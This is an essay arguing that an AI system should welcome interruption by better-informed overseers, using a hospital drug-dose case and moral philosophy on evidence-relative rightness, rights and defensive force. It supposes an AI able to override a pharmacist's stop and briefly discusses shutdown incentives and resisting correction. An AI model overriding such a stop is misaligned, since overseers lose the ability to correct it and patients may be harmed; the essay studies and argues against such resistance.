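# Why an AI system should welcome interruption by better-informed overseers

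## The agent, the person at risk and the bystander who knows more

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition not to resist when the people responsible for it stop, correct or change it. AI safety researchers treat it largely as an engineering problem, because a machine with almost any goal has an incentive to stay switched on. It also raises a moral question. Suppose a system is about to do something that its evidence supports, and a person who knows more tries to stop it. Does the system act wrongly if it continues, and does it wrong anyone in particular? Moral philosophers studied similar questions long before anyone asked this one about machines, mostly using examples about doctors, drivers and trapped miners.

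Suppose a hospital's AI system is about to release a routine drug dose. Based on the patient's record, the chance of a severe reaction is 1%. Helping the patient is worth +10, a severe reaction is worth −500, and withholding the dose is worth 0. The expected loss from a reaction is 5, which is less than the near-certain gain of 10, so on these figures the system should release the dose. But a pharmacist has just read a test result that is not in the record, and presses stop. The system can override the stop.

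The system is the agent, and the patient is the person at risk. The pharmacist is what moral philosophers call a bystander, a third party who can intervene.

### Three ways to judge the same dose

Suppose the test result means that this patient will have the severe reaction. Whether it would be right to release the dose then depends on which information we use to judge the act. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains several answers that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished in his book *On What Matters*. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, supposing those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if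 it would be wrong supposing the agent's actual beliefs were true, however the agent came by them.

With the bad test result, releasing the dose is wrong in the fact-relative sense. It is right in the evidence-relative sense, since the record supports it, and right in the belief-relative sense, since the system has read the record correctly. ("Belief" can mean simply the estimate on which the system acts; nothing here depends on whether machines have minds.)

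The system's evidence and beliefs would differ if the record contained a note of a severe reaction to the same drug some years ago and the system misread the note as being about a different drug. It would still put the risk at 1%. Releasing the dose would then be right relative to its beliefs but wrong relative to its evidence, because the warning was in the record.

| Version of the case | Releasing, by all the facts | Releasing, by the system's evidence | Releasing, by the system's beliefs |
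|---|---|---|---|
| No warning in the record; the patient will react | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No warning in the record; the patient will not react | Right | Right | Right |
| Warning in the record, misread; the patient will react | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Warning in the record, misread; the patient will not react | Right | Wrong | Right |

The bottom row may look odd because nobody comes to harm. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a similar case in which someone snatches candy from a baby for fun and throws it in the dirt, unaware that it is poisoned. The thief has saved a life but still deserves criticism. A system that gets lucky after a misreading can also be criticized, though for carelessness rather than selfishness.

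The problem with the belief-relative reading is that it gives "Right" in every row of the last column, so the misreading never counts as a fault. In *What We Together Do*, an early draft, Parfit (1988) defined the rightness that should guide decisions by what the agent has reason to believe, and added that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act. Kiesewetter (2011) similarly objects in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* that, on a belief-relative view, people could escape a requirement by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. In the same way, a software fault in a hospital system would excuse the harm it caused. The evidence-relative reading is therefore the one to use when deciding what the system should do.

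Evidence-relative rightness, in the sense needed here, depends on the agent's own evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes the reason that Frank Jackson, another philosopher in this debate, gave in a 1991 paper: in acting, "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time", and not what is available to someone else. The test result is available to someone in the hospital but not to the system, so the pharmacist's knowledge doesn't affect the evidence-relative verdict until some of it reaches the system, for example through a stop.

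### Acting on the evidence is different from guessing the best outcome

Philosophers disagree about which of these readings settles what an agent ought to do. Objectivists, among them G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that it depends on all the facts. Perspectivists, among them H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, hold that it depends only on facts the agent has access to. Fox (2019) explains in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* why it doesn't help much to say that both are right, each about a different "ought". A doctor who knows that she ought in one sense to prescribe pill A, and in another sense to prescribe pill B, still has to choose between them.

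If the evidence points firmly to pill A but pill B is actually the cure, intuitions divide, and Fox expects an appeal to intuition alone to end in stalemate. Jackson's doctor case, from the same 1991 paper, is a bigger problem for the objectivist. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

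Jill should obviously give drug A. Yet she knows that A is not the best choice given all the facts, because one of the other two drugs, B or C, would cure John completely. A rule of choosing the option most likely to turn out best would rank A last, because A has no chance of being the best option, while B and C each have an even chance. To cure a rash, Jill would then have to accept an even chance of killing John.

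Parfit put numbers on a similar case. Floodwater is rising on ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing Gate 1 saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing Gate 2 does the reverse. Closing Gate 3 saves nine wherever they are. Closing Gate 1 or Gate 2 would save five on average, so Gate 3 is the right one to close, even though one of the other gates would save all ten. Parfit called the quantity to maximise "expected goodness", which is the sum of the value of each possible effect multiplied by its chance of happening.

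Objectivists agree that Jill would deserve blame for giving B or C, but deny it follows that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter answers that this leaves Jill no way to reach the choice everyone thinks reasonable. Worse, if she believes she ought not to give A, and intends to do what she believes she ought, she will gamble on B or C. Kiesewetter finds this decisive, but not everyone does. Fox notes that the objectivist Peter Graham has a detailed account of how an objectivist theory could guide a conscientious person who lacks some of the facts. Both camps agree that giving A is the only reasonable thing for Jill to do, so the dispute matters less for the design of a hospital system than it might seem.

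In the dose case, guessing which action will turn out best and acting on the evidence lead to the same choice. Releasing the dose is 99% likely to turn out best, and the evidence also supports it. If the chance of a severe reaction were 5%, the two methods would lead to different choices. Releasing would still turn out best nineteen times in twenty, but a 5% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 25, far more than the gain of 10. The system should then withhold the dose, even though it thinks the dose would very probably do good.

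Cases like these also show a flaw in how Parfit worded his definition of the evidence-relative sense. He asked what would be wrong if the beliefs that the evidence supports were true. In the miners' case, the evidence supports believing that the miners are in one shaft or the other and that nobody knows which. Those beliefs are already true, but the cautious choice still isn't the best one given all the facts. Kiesewetter (2012) raises this problem in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, using a later version of the case with a hundred miners. It is safer to say that an act is right in the evidence-relative sense when the agent's evidence supports it, given both the odds and the stakes.

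In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer draw a further consequence from a version of the case in which the rescuer can block one of two shafts or do nothing, and ten of the hundred people die if the rescuer does nothing. The rescuer knows that an all-knowing adviser would recommend blocking a shaft, since blocking the correct one saves everybody, but should block neither without knowing which one is correct. Knowing what kind of act would be best is no reason to do an act of that kind without knowing the detail that makes it safe.

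In Kiesewetter's continuation of Jackson's case, a third person knows that drug C is the cure and can tell Jill so. This person would naturally say, "You ought to give C!" That is awkward for perspectivists, because the adviser does not seem to be making a mistake, yet on Jill's evidence up to that moment she ought to give A. Kiesewetter responds by paying close attention to the time at which each judgement applies. The pharmacist is in much the same position as this adviser, but also has a button to press.

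### Starting, stopping and resisting

The dose case raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system may start to release the dose, whether the pharmacist may stop it, and whether the system may resist after being stopped.

Even when an agent is right to start an action, others may be permitted to stop it. Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, gives an example. A guest asks for sugar in her tea, and neither she nor her host has any way of knowing that someone has poisoned the sugar. On the perspectivist view, the host ought to add the sugar. Others may still permissibly stop the host in reasonable ways, even though the host has done nothing to deserve the interruption.

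Permission to stop an agent also doesn't settle whether the agent may resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives cases on both sides. A man who is trying to murder someone out of jealousy may not fight back when his victim uses force against him. But suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one workman. Many think the bystander may do this, and some philosophers hold that the workman may still forcibly resist, in defence of his own rights. The hospital system has a weaker claim to resist than the workman, because it has no life of its own at stake and a mistaken stop would lose only the patient's benefit of 10.

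The system also has more evidence when it decides whether to override a stop than it had when it started. It prepared the dose from the record alone, but since then a pharmacist who can see results that it cannot has told it to stop. Permission to start therefore does not automatically include permission to continue. How much a stop given without a reason should change the system's estimate is a separate question.

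To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that particular person, which is different from acting badly in general. In Bruno's example, someone who impermissibly reads another person's diary acts wrongly and also wrongs its owner. In the hospital case, the patient is the most obvious person who might be wronged, though philosophers disagree about whether an agent that could not have known of the danger can wrong anyone.

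An overseer is a person assigned to supervise an AI system who can stop or correct it. The pharmacist is both an overseer and a bystander. A visitor who happened to see the test result and pulled out the drip would be only a bystander, with the same information but no assigned role. The distinction matters because some reasons for giving way come from what a person knows and others from their job.

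Deference means letting the overseer's decision settle whether the action goes ahead. A system that recalculates the risk after the pharmacist's instruction to stop, then acts on its own new figure, has listened to the pharmacist without deferring.

Corrigibility is a standing disposition, so it is broader than deference on a single occasion. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) use the word for a system that goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. The creators decide what counts as a correction, so the definition applies even if they are mistaken. Soares and colleagues also looked for ways to design a system's goals so that it has no incentive either to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or to get them to press it.

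A corrigible system can still object. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector towards instructions. But if an appropriate person tries to stop one of Claude's actions, Claude should not use illegitimate means to resist. Anthropic acknowledges a tension here, because a system with good values might want to continue if it were confident that its action was good for people.

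Unless otherwise stated, each variation of the dose case assumes that the pharmacist knows more than the system about this patient and that the system has good reason to think so. It might know, for instance, that pharmacists see laboratory results before they reach the record. Without such a reason, the system could not tell the pharmacist's interruption from one by someone who knew less. The pharmacist can still make mistakes. We represent these with an error rate, meaning the chance that the overseer stops a good action or allows a bad one, which a hospital can estimate by checking past decisions against what happened to the patients.

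## Whether an agent that follows its evidence can still wrong someone

Suppose nobody stops the hospital's system. The record supports releasing the dose, so the system releases it, and the patient has the severe reaction. Even the most careful reading of the record would not have revealed the danger. Did the system wrong the patient, or was the patient unlucky?

A patient harmed by bad luck can expect sympathy and treatment, while one who was wronged can also expect an explanation and perhaps compensation. This assumes that the patient agreed to a routine dose and nobody mentioned a severe reaction. A patient who had knowingly accepted a 1% chance of one would have a weaker complaint, since people can waive many of their rights by consenting.

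### Wrong, but without blame

For objectivists, releasing the dose was wrong because of what it did to the patient, and the system's ignorance affects only whether it is to blame. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, gives the example of Chen, who can help Gomez look for her wallet by switching on a light. Chen has no way of knowing that someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Objectivists hold that flipping the switch would be wrong, though Chen would not deserve blame for it. They can even hold that she would deserve blame for leaving the switch alone, although that is the right thing to do, because as far as she knows she would be refusing Gomez an easy favour.

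On this view, blameless wrongdoing is common. A guest who leaves a party with someone else's jacket, with no way of knowing it isn't theirs, violates the owner's right to it but does not deserve indignation. Releasing the dose is the same kind of act with much worse results.

The positive arguments for objectivism in a 2010 paper by Graham start from how people think about obligation. When people learn something new and change their minds about what they were obliged to do, they often feel they have discovered what their obligation was all along. In the second argument, Phoebe has promised Kenneth that she will turn on a light at 6 p.m. It is 6 p.m., but all her evidence indicates that it isn't. She asks you what she is obliged to do, and you, knowing the time, tell her that she is obliged to turn on the light. That seems true, but it could not be if her obligation depended on her evidence.

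Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, rejects both arguments. In one case, a doctor, Luke, has two syringes, one holding a cure and the other a lethal poison, and someone has switched the labels. If a colleague tells Luke about the switch, he is at least as likely to think that his obligation has just changed as that he was mistaken about it before. In Phoebe's case, your answer gives her evidence that it is 6 p.m., so on any view she is obliged to turn on the light once you have spoken. But Spelman recognises that this reply doesn't cover a version in which you keep your judgement to yourself.

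The silent version has a close parallel in the hospital, where a pharmacist who has just read the test result may think, before saying anything, "That dose ought not to go out." An objectivist can take this thought literally, but a perspectivist has to interpret it differently, for instance as a claim about what the pharmacist's own evidence supports. The philosopher Elinor Mason treats such remarks this way. Her reading is natural enough that ordinary talk about obligation doesn't settle the dispute.

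Spelman also doubts the jacket example. Taking a wrong turn on the way to a party is a mistake but not a moral one, and taking the wrong jacket may be the same. If the guest finds unfamiliar keys in the pocket, goes back and swaps the jackets, the guest seems to owe the owner nothing, which would be odd if the guest had violated the owner's rights. Objectivists can answer that the guest has an excuse. The example is also a weak test, because the owner got the jacket back undamaged. The patient's injury is a better one, since it is much harder to accept that nobody owes anything in that case.

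### No wrong without an unreasonable risk

Perspectivists hold that the system did what it ought to have done. Their main argument comes from Jackson's case of the three drugs, which *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (Zimmerman 2007) adapts to the question of who wrongs whom. A doctor driving to a patient can take route A, which takes 30 minutes, or gamble on B or C, one of which takes 25 minutes while the other takes two hours. Unless saving five minutes matters a great deal, the doctor ought to take route A.

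Suppose the doctor instead tosses a coin, takes route B and arrives in 25 minutes, sooner than by route A. The patient could still reasonably be angry on learning about the coin, and Zimmerman concludes that the doctor wronged the patient by gambling. Whether an agent wrongs someone therefore depends at least partly on the risks the agent can see. The example shows that taking an unreasonable risk can wrong someone even if no harm results, but it leaves open whether an agent can also wrong someone by causing harm without taking such a risk.

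Objectivists can avoid reckless choices as well. Graham argues that a conscientious person can feed an objective theory's verdicts on each possible outcome into a reasonable decision theory and act on the result. Such a person would knowingly commit a minor wrong to avoid a serious risk of a grave one. An objectivist hospital system would therefore release the dose too, because the 1% chance of a grave wrong does not outweigh the 99% chance of failing the patient by withholding treatment.

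Because the two camps agree about what to do, some have asked whether they still disagree about anything. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, a 2021 blog post responding to Graham, suggests that both sides may be right about different things. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how well things actually go, and decides by asking what the evidence supports. That seems a fair account of deciding whether to release a dose, but it doesn't address whether the injured patient has a claim afterwards, and the two camps still disagree about that.

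### Why universal rights are awkward for perspectivists

The difficulty for perspectivists is that people seem to have rights that don't depend on what anybody else knows. Bruno turns this into a trilemma, using the right to keep a diary private. In the example, called Twin Impersonation, Sam would like to read the diary of his flatmate Rayan, who has never agreed to it. Consider three claims:

1. If Rayan has not consented to Sam's reading her diary, she has a right against him that he not read it.
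2. Rayan has such a right if and only if Sam has an obligation, owed to her, not to read it.
3. If Sam has an obligation not to read the diary, he ought not to read it.

Together, the three claims imply that Sam ought not to read the diary without Rayan's consent. Suppose Rayan has an identical twin, Riya, whom Sam has never heard of. Riya pretends to be Rayan, tells Sam he may read the diary, and explains where to find it. Rayan still hasn't consented. But on the perspectivist view, her lack of consent can affect what Sam ought to do only if he has access to that fact, and he doesn't. Perspectivism therefore implies that it is false that he ought to leave the diary alone. This contradicts the three claims, so a perspectivist must reject at least one of them.

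The third claim is the obvious candidate, because some obligations give way to weightier ones. In another of Bruno's examples, Riya is unconscious after an accident and the paramedics urgently need her blood group. Sam knows that the twins share a blood group and that Rayan has written her own in her diary. He may read the diary, but he still has his obligation to Rayan and will owe her an explanation. We could therefore weaken the third claim so that an obligation not to do something always provides a *reason* not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

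That resolves the contradiction in the accident but not in the impersonation. In the accident, Sam has a reason to leave the diary alone and a stronger reason to open it. After Riya's trick, the perspectivist view implies that privacy gives him no reason to leave it alone.

The dose case has the same structure as the diary case, but the right at stake is a right not to receive a drug that will cause you serious injury. If the patient holds that right against the system, the system has an obligation, and so a reason, to withhold the dose. But the fact that makes the dose dangerous is in a test result that the system can't see. Likewise, the guest who is served poisoned sugar surely has a right that nobody poison her, but her host has no access to the fact that the sugar is poisonous.

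### Rights that depend on the agent's evidence

Zimmerman avoids the contradiction by giving up the first claim in its familiar form. In his example, a borrower has promised to return a book by Friday and can choose between two delivery services. All the borrower's evidence favours service A, so the borrower uses it, and it loses the book. The loss set back the lender's interest in having the book returned. But according to Zimmerman, the lender's *right* was only that the borrower choose whichever option gave the best prospect of returning the book. The borrower did so and therefore violated no right.

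In the same way, the patient's right was to have the system choose the best option given its evidence. The system did this, so it did not wrong the patient. If the record had contained a warning that the system misread, releasing the dose would have violated the patient's right even if the patient had not reacted. The doctor who tossed the coin likewise wronged a patient who benefited from the result.

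Zimmerman holds that obligations can recur, which makes the view less harsh on the lender than it may sound. Once the borrower learns that the book never arrived, he has a new obligation to find it or send a replacement. By analogy, once the system learns of the reaction, it would have a new obligation to do what it can for the patient, such as alerting a doctor. This obligation comes from the patient's continuing interest and the new evidence. It isn't redress for an earlier wrong, since on this view there was none.

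Bruno objects that the view gives people too few rights. Rayan would have a right to privacy against Sam until her twin lied to him, and would then lose it without having done or known anything. Zimmerman also allows that an agent's perspective may support false moral claims. If slaveholders in the ancient Hittite kingdom were so ignorant that they could not have discovered that slavery was wrong, their slaves would have had no right to freedom against them. A slave who reasoned correctly from human dignity to a right to be free would have been mistaken. A liberation movement could not have demanded that slaveholders respect this right until it had created the right by changing what they could know.

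Bruno also complains that the view creates rights nobody would want. Fang, who is abroad, needs urgent treatment for an infection and has a fatal allergy to penicillin. She tries to warn the doctor, but they share no language, and the doctor reasonably takes her distress for a plea to hurry. The doctor's evidence supports giving penicillin, and Fang has a right to good treatment. If rights depend on the evidence of the person who owes the duty, Fang has a right to be given the drug that will kill her. This seems absurd even if the doctor ought to give penicillin, because the point of a right is that its holder can sensibly insist on it. The patient in the dose case would likewise have a right to the harmful dose.

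A defender could use a distinction that Zimmerman draws for a different purpose. Suppose the book did arrive but the borrower's later evidence indicates that it didn't. Zimmerman says the borrower ought to send a replacement but does not owe this *to the lender*, who already has the book. Perhaps the doctor similarly ought to give penicillin without owing it to Fang. That would remove the absurd right, but it would also make the lender's right to a second book depend on whether the first one arrived, which is a fact outside the borrower's evidence. If such facts can remove a right, it is harder to explain why they can never create one.

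### Infringing a right with no reason to hold back

A simpler option is that people have both a right against being harmed and a right against unreasonable risks of harm. Zimmerman rejects this because the corresponding obligations would often conflict. If the only delivery service that will succeed is the one the evidence counts against, the borrower will violate one of these obligations whichever service they choose.

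Bruno accepts both kinds of right and gives up even the weakened third claim. On this proposal, an obligation normally gives the agent a reason to comply, but not when the agent has no access to the facts behind it. Sam has an obligation to Rayan throughout, but after Riya's trick it gives him no reason to leave the diary alone. He may therefore read the diary, and doing so *infringes* Rayan's right without *violating* it. The proposal also partly answers the worry about conflict. The borrower has two obligations, but only the one based on available evidence bears on which service to choose.

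According to Bruno, a right can still be worth having even if it sometimes gives nobody a reason to respect it. Right holders can demand that others comply, and the demand can give an ignorant person the evidence they lacked. Right holders also have claims afterwards. Bruno concedes that the proposal departs a long way from how most people think about rights.

To see where those claims come from, imagine someone who breaks into a cabin they believe they have just bought, because pranksters have carefully switched the signs. Once the truth comes out, the intruder owes the owner an explanation and plausibly compensation for the damage. The intruder would owe nothing to a former owner who had sold the cabin the week before. The owner's right explains the difference, even though it gave the intruder no reason to stay out. These duties also depend on evidence, so the intruder doesn't have them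 until the mistake is discovered, but the owner may point it out.

What an agent owes depends on which right it infringed. An agent that exposes someone to an unreasonable risk but causes no harm mainly owes an apology, because exposing someone to that risk shows disregard for them. An agent that causes harm through no fault of its own mainly owes compensation, and one that causes harm carelessly owes both.

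The dose case before any stop then looks like this:

| View | No warning in the record; the patient reacts | Warning in the record, misread; the patient does not react |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism, as Graham defends it | Releasing is wrong but blameless, and breaches a duty to the patient | Releasing is right, though the careless reading deserves criticism |
| Rights only against risks, as Zimmerman holds | Releasing is right and wrongs nobody; a new duty to help arises once the reaction is known | Releasing is wrong and wrongs the patient, who comes to no harm |
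| Both kinds of right, as Bruno holds | Releasing is permissible but infringes the patient's right; explanation and probably compensation follow | Releasing is wrong and breaches the right against risk; an apology follows |

If wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to them, then in the first column the system wrongs the patient on both the objectivist view and Bruno's. Only objectivists also hold that the system ought to have withheld the dose.

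Not everyone agrees that an innocent breach wrongs someone. Sandy Steel, reviewing a book by Nico Cornell for Jotwell, imagines a roofer who works to the highest standards and promises that a roof will last twenty years. It fails after ten because of an undetectable flaw in one piece of timber. Steel thinks resentment and guilt would both be misplaced, and that the roofer has only a special reason to regret the failure and perhaps to say so. But a leaking roof is less serious than a severe drug reaction, and Steel's customer never believed the promise. The roofer also promised an outcome beyond anyone's control, whereas the patient's complaint is about something the system did to the patient's body.

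Cornell's own examples, by contrast, are of wrongs that don't violate the victim's rights. In one, someone overhears a co-worker lying to a customer that a bridge is open, relies on it in a medical emergency, and is greatly distressed to find the bridge closed. Cornell holds that the liar wronged the eavesdropper, even though the liar could not have foreseen harming them. But the liar was already behaving badly towards the customer. When Steel changes the lie into a careless mistake, the grievance becomes less clear, and in the dose case there isn't even carelessness. The patient's claim therefore has to rest on a right against the harm itself, and of the perspectivist accounts, only Bruno's provides one.

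### Whether a machine can owe anyone anything

All these views assume that the agent can have obligations, and perhaps a hospital's AI system can't. Graham remarks that, arguably, only beings with the concepts of right and wrong can act rightly or wrongly, and many people think this is why very small children and most animals can do neither. A program that compares a probability with a threshold has no such concepts. A large language model can discuss right and wrong at length, but whether it therefore has the concepts is a harder question, and comparisons with infants don't settle it.

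If the system cannot have obligations, the patient cannot have rights against it, because each right corresponds to an obligation. The system could then injure the patient, as a falling branch can, but could not wrong them.

Some philosophers think that a person can infringe a right without exercising any agency. Bruno mentions someone who enters your house under an irresistible hypnotic suggestion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's cases of people who are about to fall on and crush someone through no action of their own. Thomson held that such a person would violate the victim's right to life, and that this helps explain why the victim may use force in self-defence. Bruno leaves open whether she was right. Even if she was, the hypnotised intruder and the falling person ordinarily have obligations and have only temporarily lost control. The cases therefore show at most that someone who has obligations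 can infringe a right without control over what happens, not that something which never had obligations can do so.

In *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, Tannenbaum separates the question of what counts as a moral agent from the question of what a moral agent is responsible for. On the second question, she claims that a person can be morally responsible for harming someone even if the act was neither wrong nor blameworthy. This doesn't make a machine responsible for anything, but it does mean that the people who build and deploy it can't deny responsibility just because they did nothing wrong.

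The hospital relies on the system roughly as the borrower relies on the delivery service. On Zimmerman's view, patients have a right to have the hospital choose an arrangement that gives them the best prospect of good treatment. A hospital would wrong its patients, including those who came to no harm, if it installed an inferior system when a better one was readily available, but it would not wrong the patient who reacts badly if it had chosen well on good evidence.

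But the hospital has different evidence from the system and from the host with the poisoned sugar. The host had no reason to expect any harm. A hospital that releases 10,000 doses like this one, each with a 1% risk, can expect about 100 severe reactions. On the figures used so far, 9,900 patients gain 10 each and 100 lose 500 each, for a net gain of 49,000. The policy is worth having, but the hospital is almost certain that it will injure some patients, though it doesn't know which ones.

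Compensation looks appropriate here even without fault. McCarthy argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that people may impose some risks on others without their consent, but that at least in some cases they must compensate anyone who is harmed. In these units, full compensation for the 100 injured patients would be 50,000, or 5 for every dose released, still leaving an overall gain. Money may not undo a severe reaction, but those who benefit could afford to repair much of the harm to the others.

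Similarly, under strict liability in law, whoever causes certain kinds of harm must pay for it without anyone proving fault. Legal theorists disagree about whether this implies a wrong. *Reasonableness and Risk* (Keating, 2025) treats strict liability as a response to a "conditional wrong", which consists in harming someone and then failing to repair the harm. On this account, paying damages doesn't buy permission to injure people. *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability* (Cappelletti, 2024) argues that harming without repairing is better seen as a moral wrong than a legal one, and that this kind of liability doesn't rest on wrongdoing at all. On either view, the injured patient can have a claim against the hospital without showing that the system is a moral agent or that anyone was careless.

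The hospital also has some control over what evidence its system has. Zimmerman notes that people can have obligations about which evidence is available to them. If the hospital knows that test results reach the pharmacist before they reach the record, it can speed up the record or install a system that lets the pharmacist halt a dose. If a safer arrangement was available at little cost, leaving the system able to override the pharmacist would be an unreasonable risk given the hospital's evidence, even if every release was reasonable given the system's evidence. The patient would then have a complaint against the hospital on any of the perspectivist views. The developer may share the responsibility, particularly if it knew how the system behaves when someone tries to stop it and did not tell the hospital.

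## What a better-informed bystander may do to stop a blameless agent

The system may release the dose based on the evidence it has. To prevent the reaction, the pharmacist, who has read the test result, may stop the dose before it reaches the patient.

Philosophers and lawyers developed their views about stopping blameless agents with people in mind, so suppose for now that a nurse is in the system's place. The nurse has read only the record and is about to inject the drug.

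### Why the nurse's permission does not rule out interruption

The nurse may give the injection, but this is only a permission. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a privilege, which means having no duty not to do something, from a claim, or right, which puts somebody else under a duty. Husak (1989), in *Justifications and the Criminal Liability of Accessories*, illustrates the difference with a two-way street. People may drive in either direction, but the state may still make the street one-way to help traffic flow, which it could not do if people had a right to drive both ways. Likewise, the nurse's evidence removes any duty not to inject, but it doesn't give the pharmacist a duty to stand back.

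The pharmacist also needs a positive reason to step in, and the patient's right not to be harmed provides one. According to *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a rescuer's permission to use force depends on the victim having that right, not on whether the victim may also use force. So the patient doesn't have to know about the danger or be able to resist it. Zimmerman would deny that the patient has such a right against a nurse who could not have known of the danger. But even on his view, the pharmacist can appeal to the patient's interest in avoiding a severe reaction.

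Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) adds in *Self-Defense* that defending someone can amount to "barging in", because we sometimes think people should fight their own battles, though not when their lives are at stake. If the patient had seen the test result and still wanted the drug, the pharmacist would need a better reason to intervene than the patient's welfare.

### How much force, and when to explain first

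In one of Thomson's cases, a man who hates you is driving a truck at you, and you have an antitank gun. You may blow up the truck if nothing else will save you. But if waving the gun and shouting a threat would make him stop, you must do that instead. This necessity requirement limits what you may do even to a would-be murderer.

Explaining before using force matters even more with a blameless agent, because an explanation is much more likely to work. The man in the truck already knows that he is about to kill you. The nurse doesn't know about the test result, and once told would no longer have evidence that supports giving the injection. If there is time to say "the test came back positive", the pharmacist should say it instead of grabbing the nurse's arm. If the needle is already at the patient's skin, the pharmacist may grab the syringe and explain afterwards.

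Force must also be proportionate to the harm it prevents. Thomson derives this from the idea that some rights are more stringent than others. You may kill to avoid being killed or losing both legs, but you may not kill to keep your wallet or hat, even if the thief is a villain. Between these extremes, the attacker's fault may matter. Thomson leaves open whether you may kill a blameless attacker to save your left foot, and what you may do when the harm is only probable. The second question arises in real hospitals because laboratory tests are sometimes wrong.

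Necessity is harder to apply when several people could stop an attacker. Suppose X can do so by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and Y by inflicting either four or three. If necessity limits each person separately, X may inflict five units and Y three, and the rule doesn't determine which of them should act. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that necessity should instead limit the total harm the attacker suffers. Only three units are then permissible, so X should let Y act. The paper reasons that defensive force is meant to avert a threat, not to punish, so it doesn't matter which person inflicts the lesser harm.

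This can be hard to apply in an emergency. If a colleague standing next to the nurse is about to move the tray away, the pharmacist doesn't need to run across the ward and knock the nurse over. But a pharmacist who cannot tell whether the colleague has noticed anything may act on the available evidence, even if the force later turns out to have been unnecessary.

### One mistaken attacker and several accounts

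Necessity and proportion limit force, but they don't explain why a blameless person should have to put up with it. McMahan (2005) introduces a useful test case in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. A man's car breaks down at night and he knocks at the nearest house for help. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and is thought to be hiding nearby. The frightened resident reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. We can add a neighbour who has a gun and knows who the visitor is. May the neighbour shoot the resident if that is the only way to save the visitor?

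Thomson's account implies that the neighbour may use the force needed to stop the resident from killing the visitor. The visitor has a right not to be killed by the resident, who will violate that right unless someone stops him. The resident therefore temporarily lacks a right against that force. He isn't at fault, but Thomson thinks people can violate rights without being at fault. The resident is not morally permitted to kill the visitor, and for Thomson this is what it means for the visitor to have a claim against him. A third party may generally do whatever the victim may do, though Thomson adds that the third party may also choose not to intervene.

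Thomson's falling people are a harder case for the account. McMahan objects that a man pushed off a cliff, like a falling boulder, exercises no agency that morality could constrain, so he can't violate a right. This objection doesn't apply to the resident, who chose to lunge. Helen Frowe raises another worry, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about people who get in the way. Thomson holds that you may not knock an innocent man off a narrow bridge to escape a gunman. But if someone who maliciously blocks an escape route violates the victim's rights by doing so, and violating rights requires neither fault nor agency, it is hard to see why the innocent man doesn't violate them too.

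On McMahan's own account, a person becomes liable to defensive force, meaning that such force would not wrong them, only if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an act that the facts don't justify. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable because driving is known to carry a small risk to others. Someone about to press a button on a phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because they had no reason to expect danger. The resident is liable because he knows that he is threatening somebody and is responsible for making sure the threat isn't unjust. McMahan admits that the resident may come closer than the driver to escaping liability.

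Responsibility comes in degrees, so this account allows less force against someone who is only slightly responsible. McMahan suggests that a pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury if the only alternative were to kill the careful driver. By the same reasoning, the visitor might have to accept a cut hand to spare the resident's life.

Alexander (2013), in *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, finds the contrast between the driver and the phone user unconvincing, because each believes the risk is tiny and each is unlucky. Drivers are also not the only people who impose risks. Following Kim Ferzan, Alexander imagines a pedestrian who lays mines along the roadside to blow up any car that veers towards her, and asks who is then endangering whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a further problem. If the resident had reason to think that the man at the door would murder the resident's child,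 attacking him would seem to be a duty. It is odd to say that someone who does what seems to be their duty has taken a gamble and must bear the harm if they are mistaken.

Jonathan Quong's 2020 book *The Morality of Defensive Force* bases liability instead on how the agent treats the victim. On this view, as Christie's *Mortal Mistakes* (2022) explains it, a person is liable if their evidence makes the act permissible only on the assumption that someone lacks a right, and that assumption is false. The resident is liable because stabbing the visitor would be permissible only if the visitor had lost his right not to be stabbed, and he hasn't. Quong describes people who act on such an assumption as going out on a "moral limb", and thinks it fair that they should bear the consequences if they are wrong. The careful driver makes no such assumption, since driving carefully is permissible even though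 everyone nearby keeps all their rights.

Christie replies with a case in which Albert diverts a runaway trolley to kill Betty, whom he hates. All the evidence indicates that diverting it will save five people, but Albert ignores this evidence, and in fact the five were never in danger. Killing Betty is permissible on that evidence because it seems to save more lives, not because she seems to lack any rights. Quong's account therefore implies that Albert isn't liable to defensive force, although he is trying to murder her. This is a serious problem for Quong's account, but it doesn't change the verdict on the resident.

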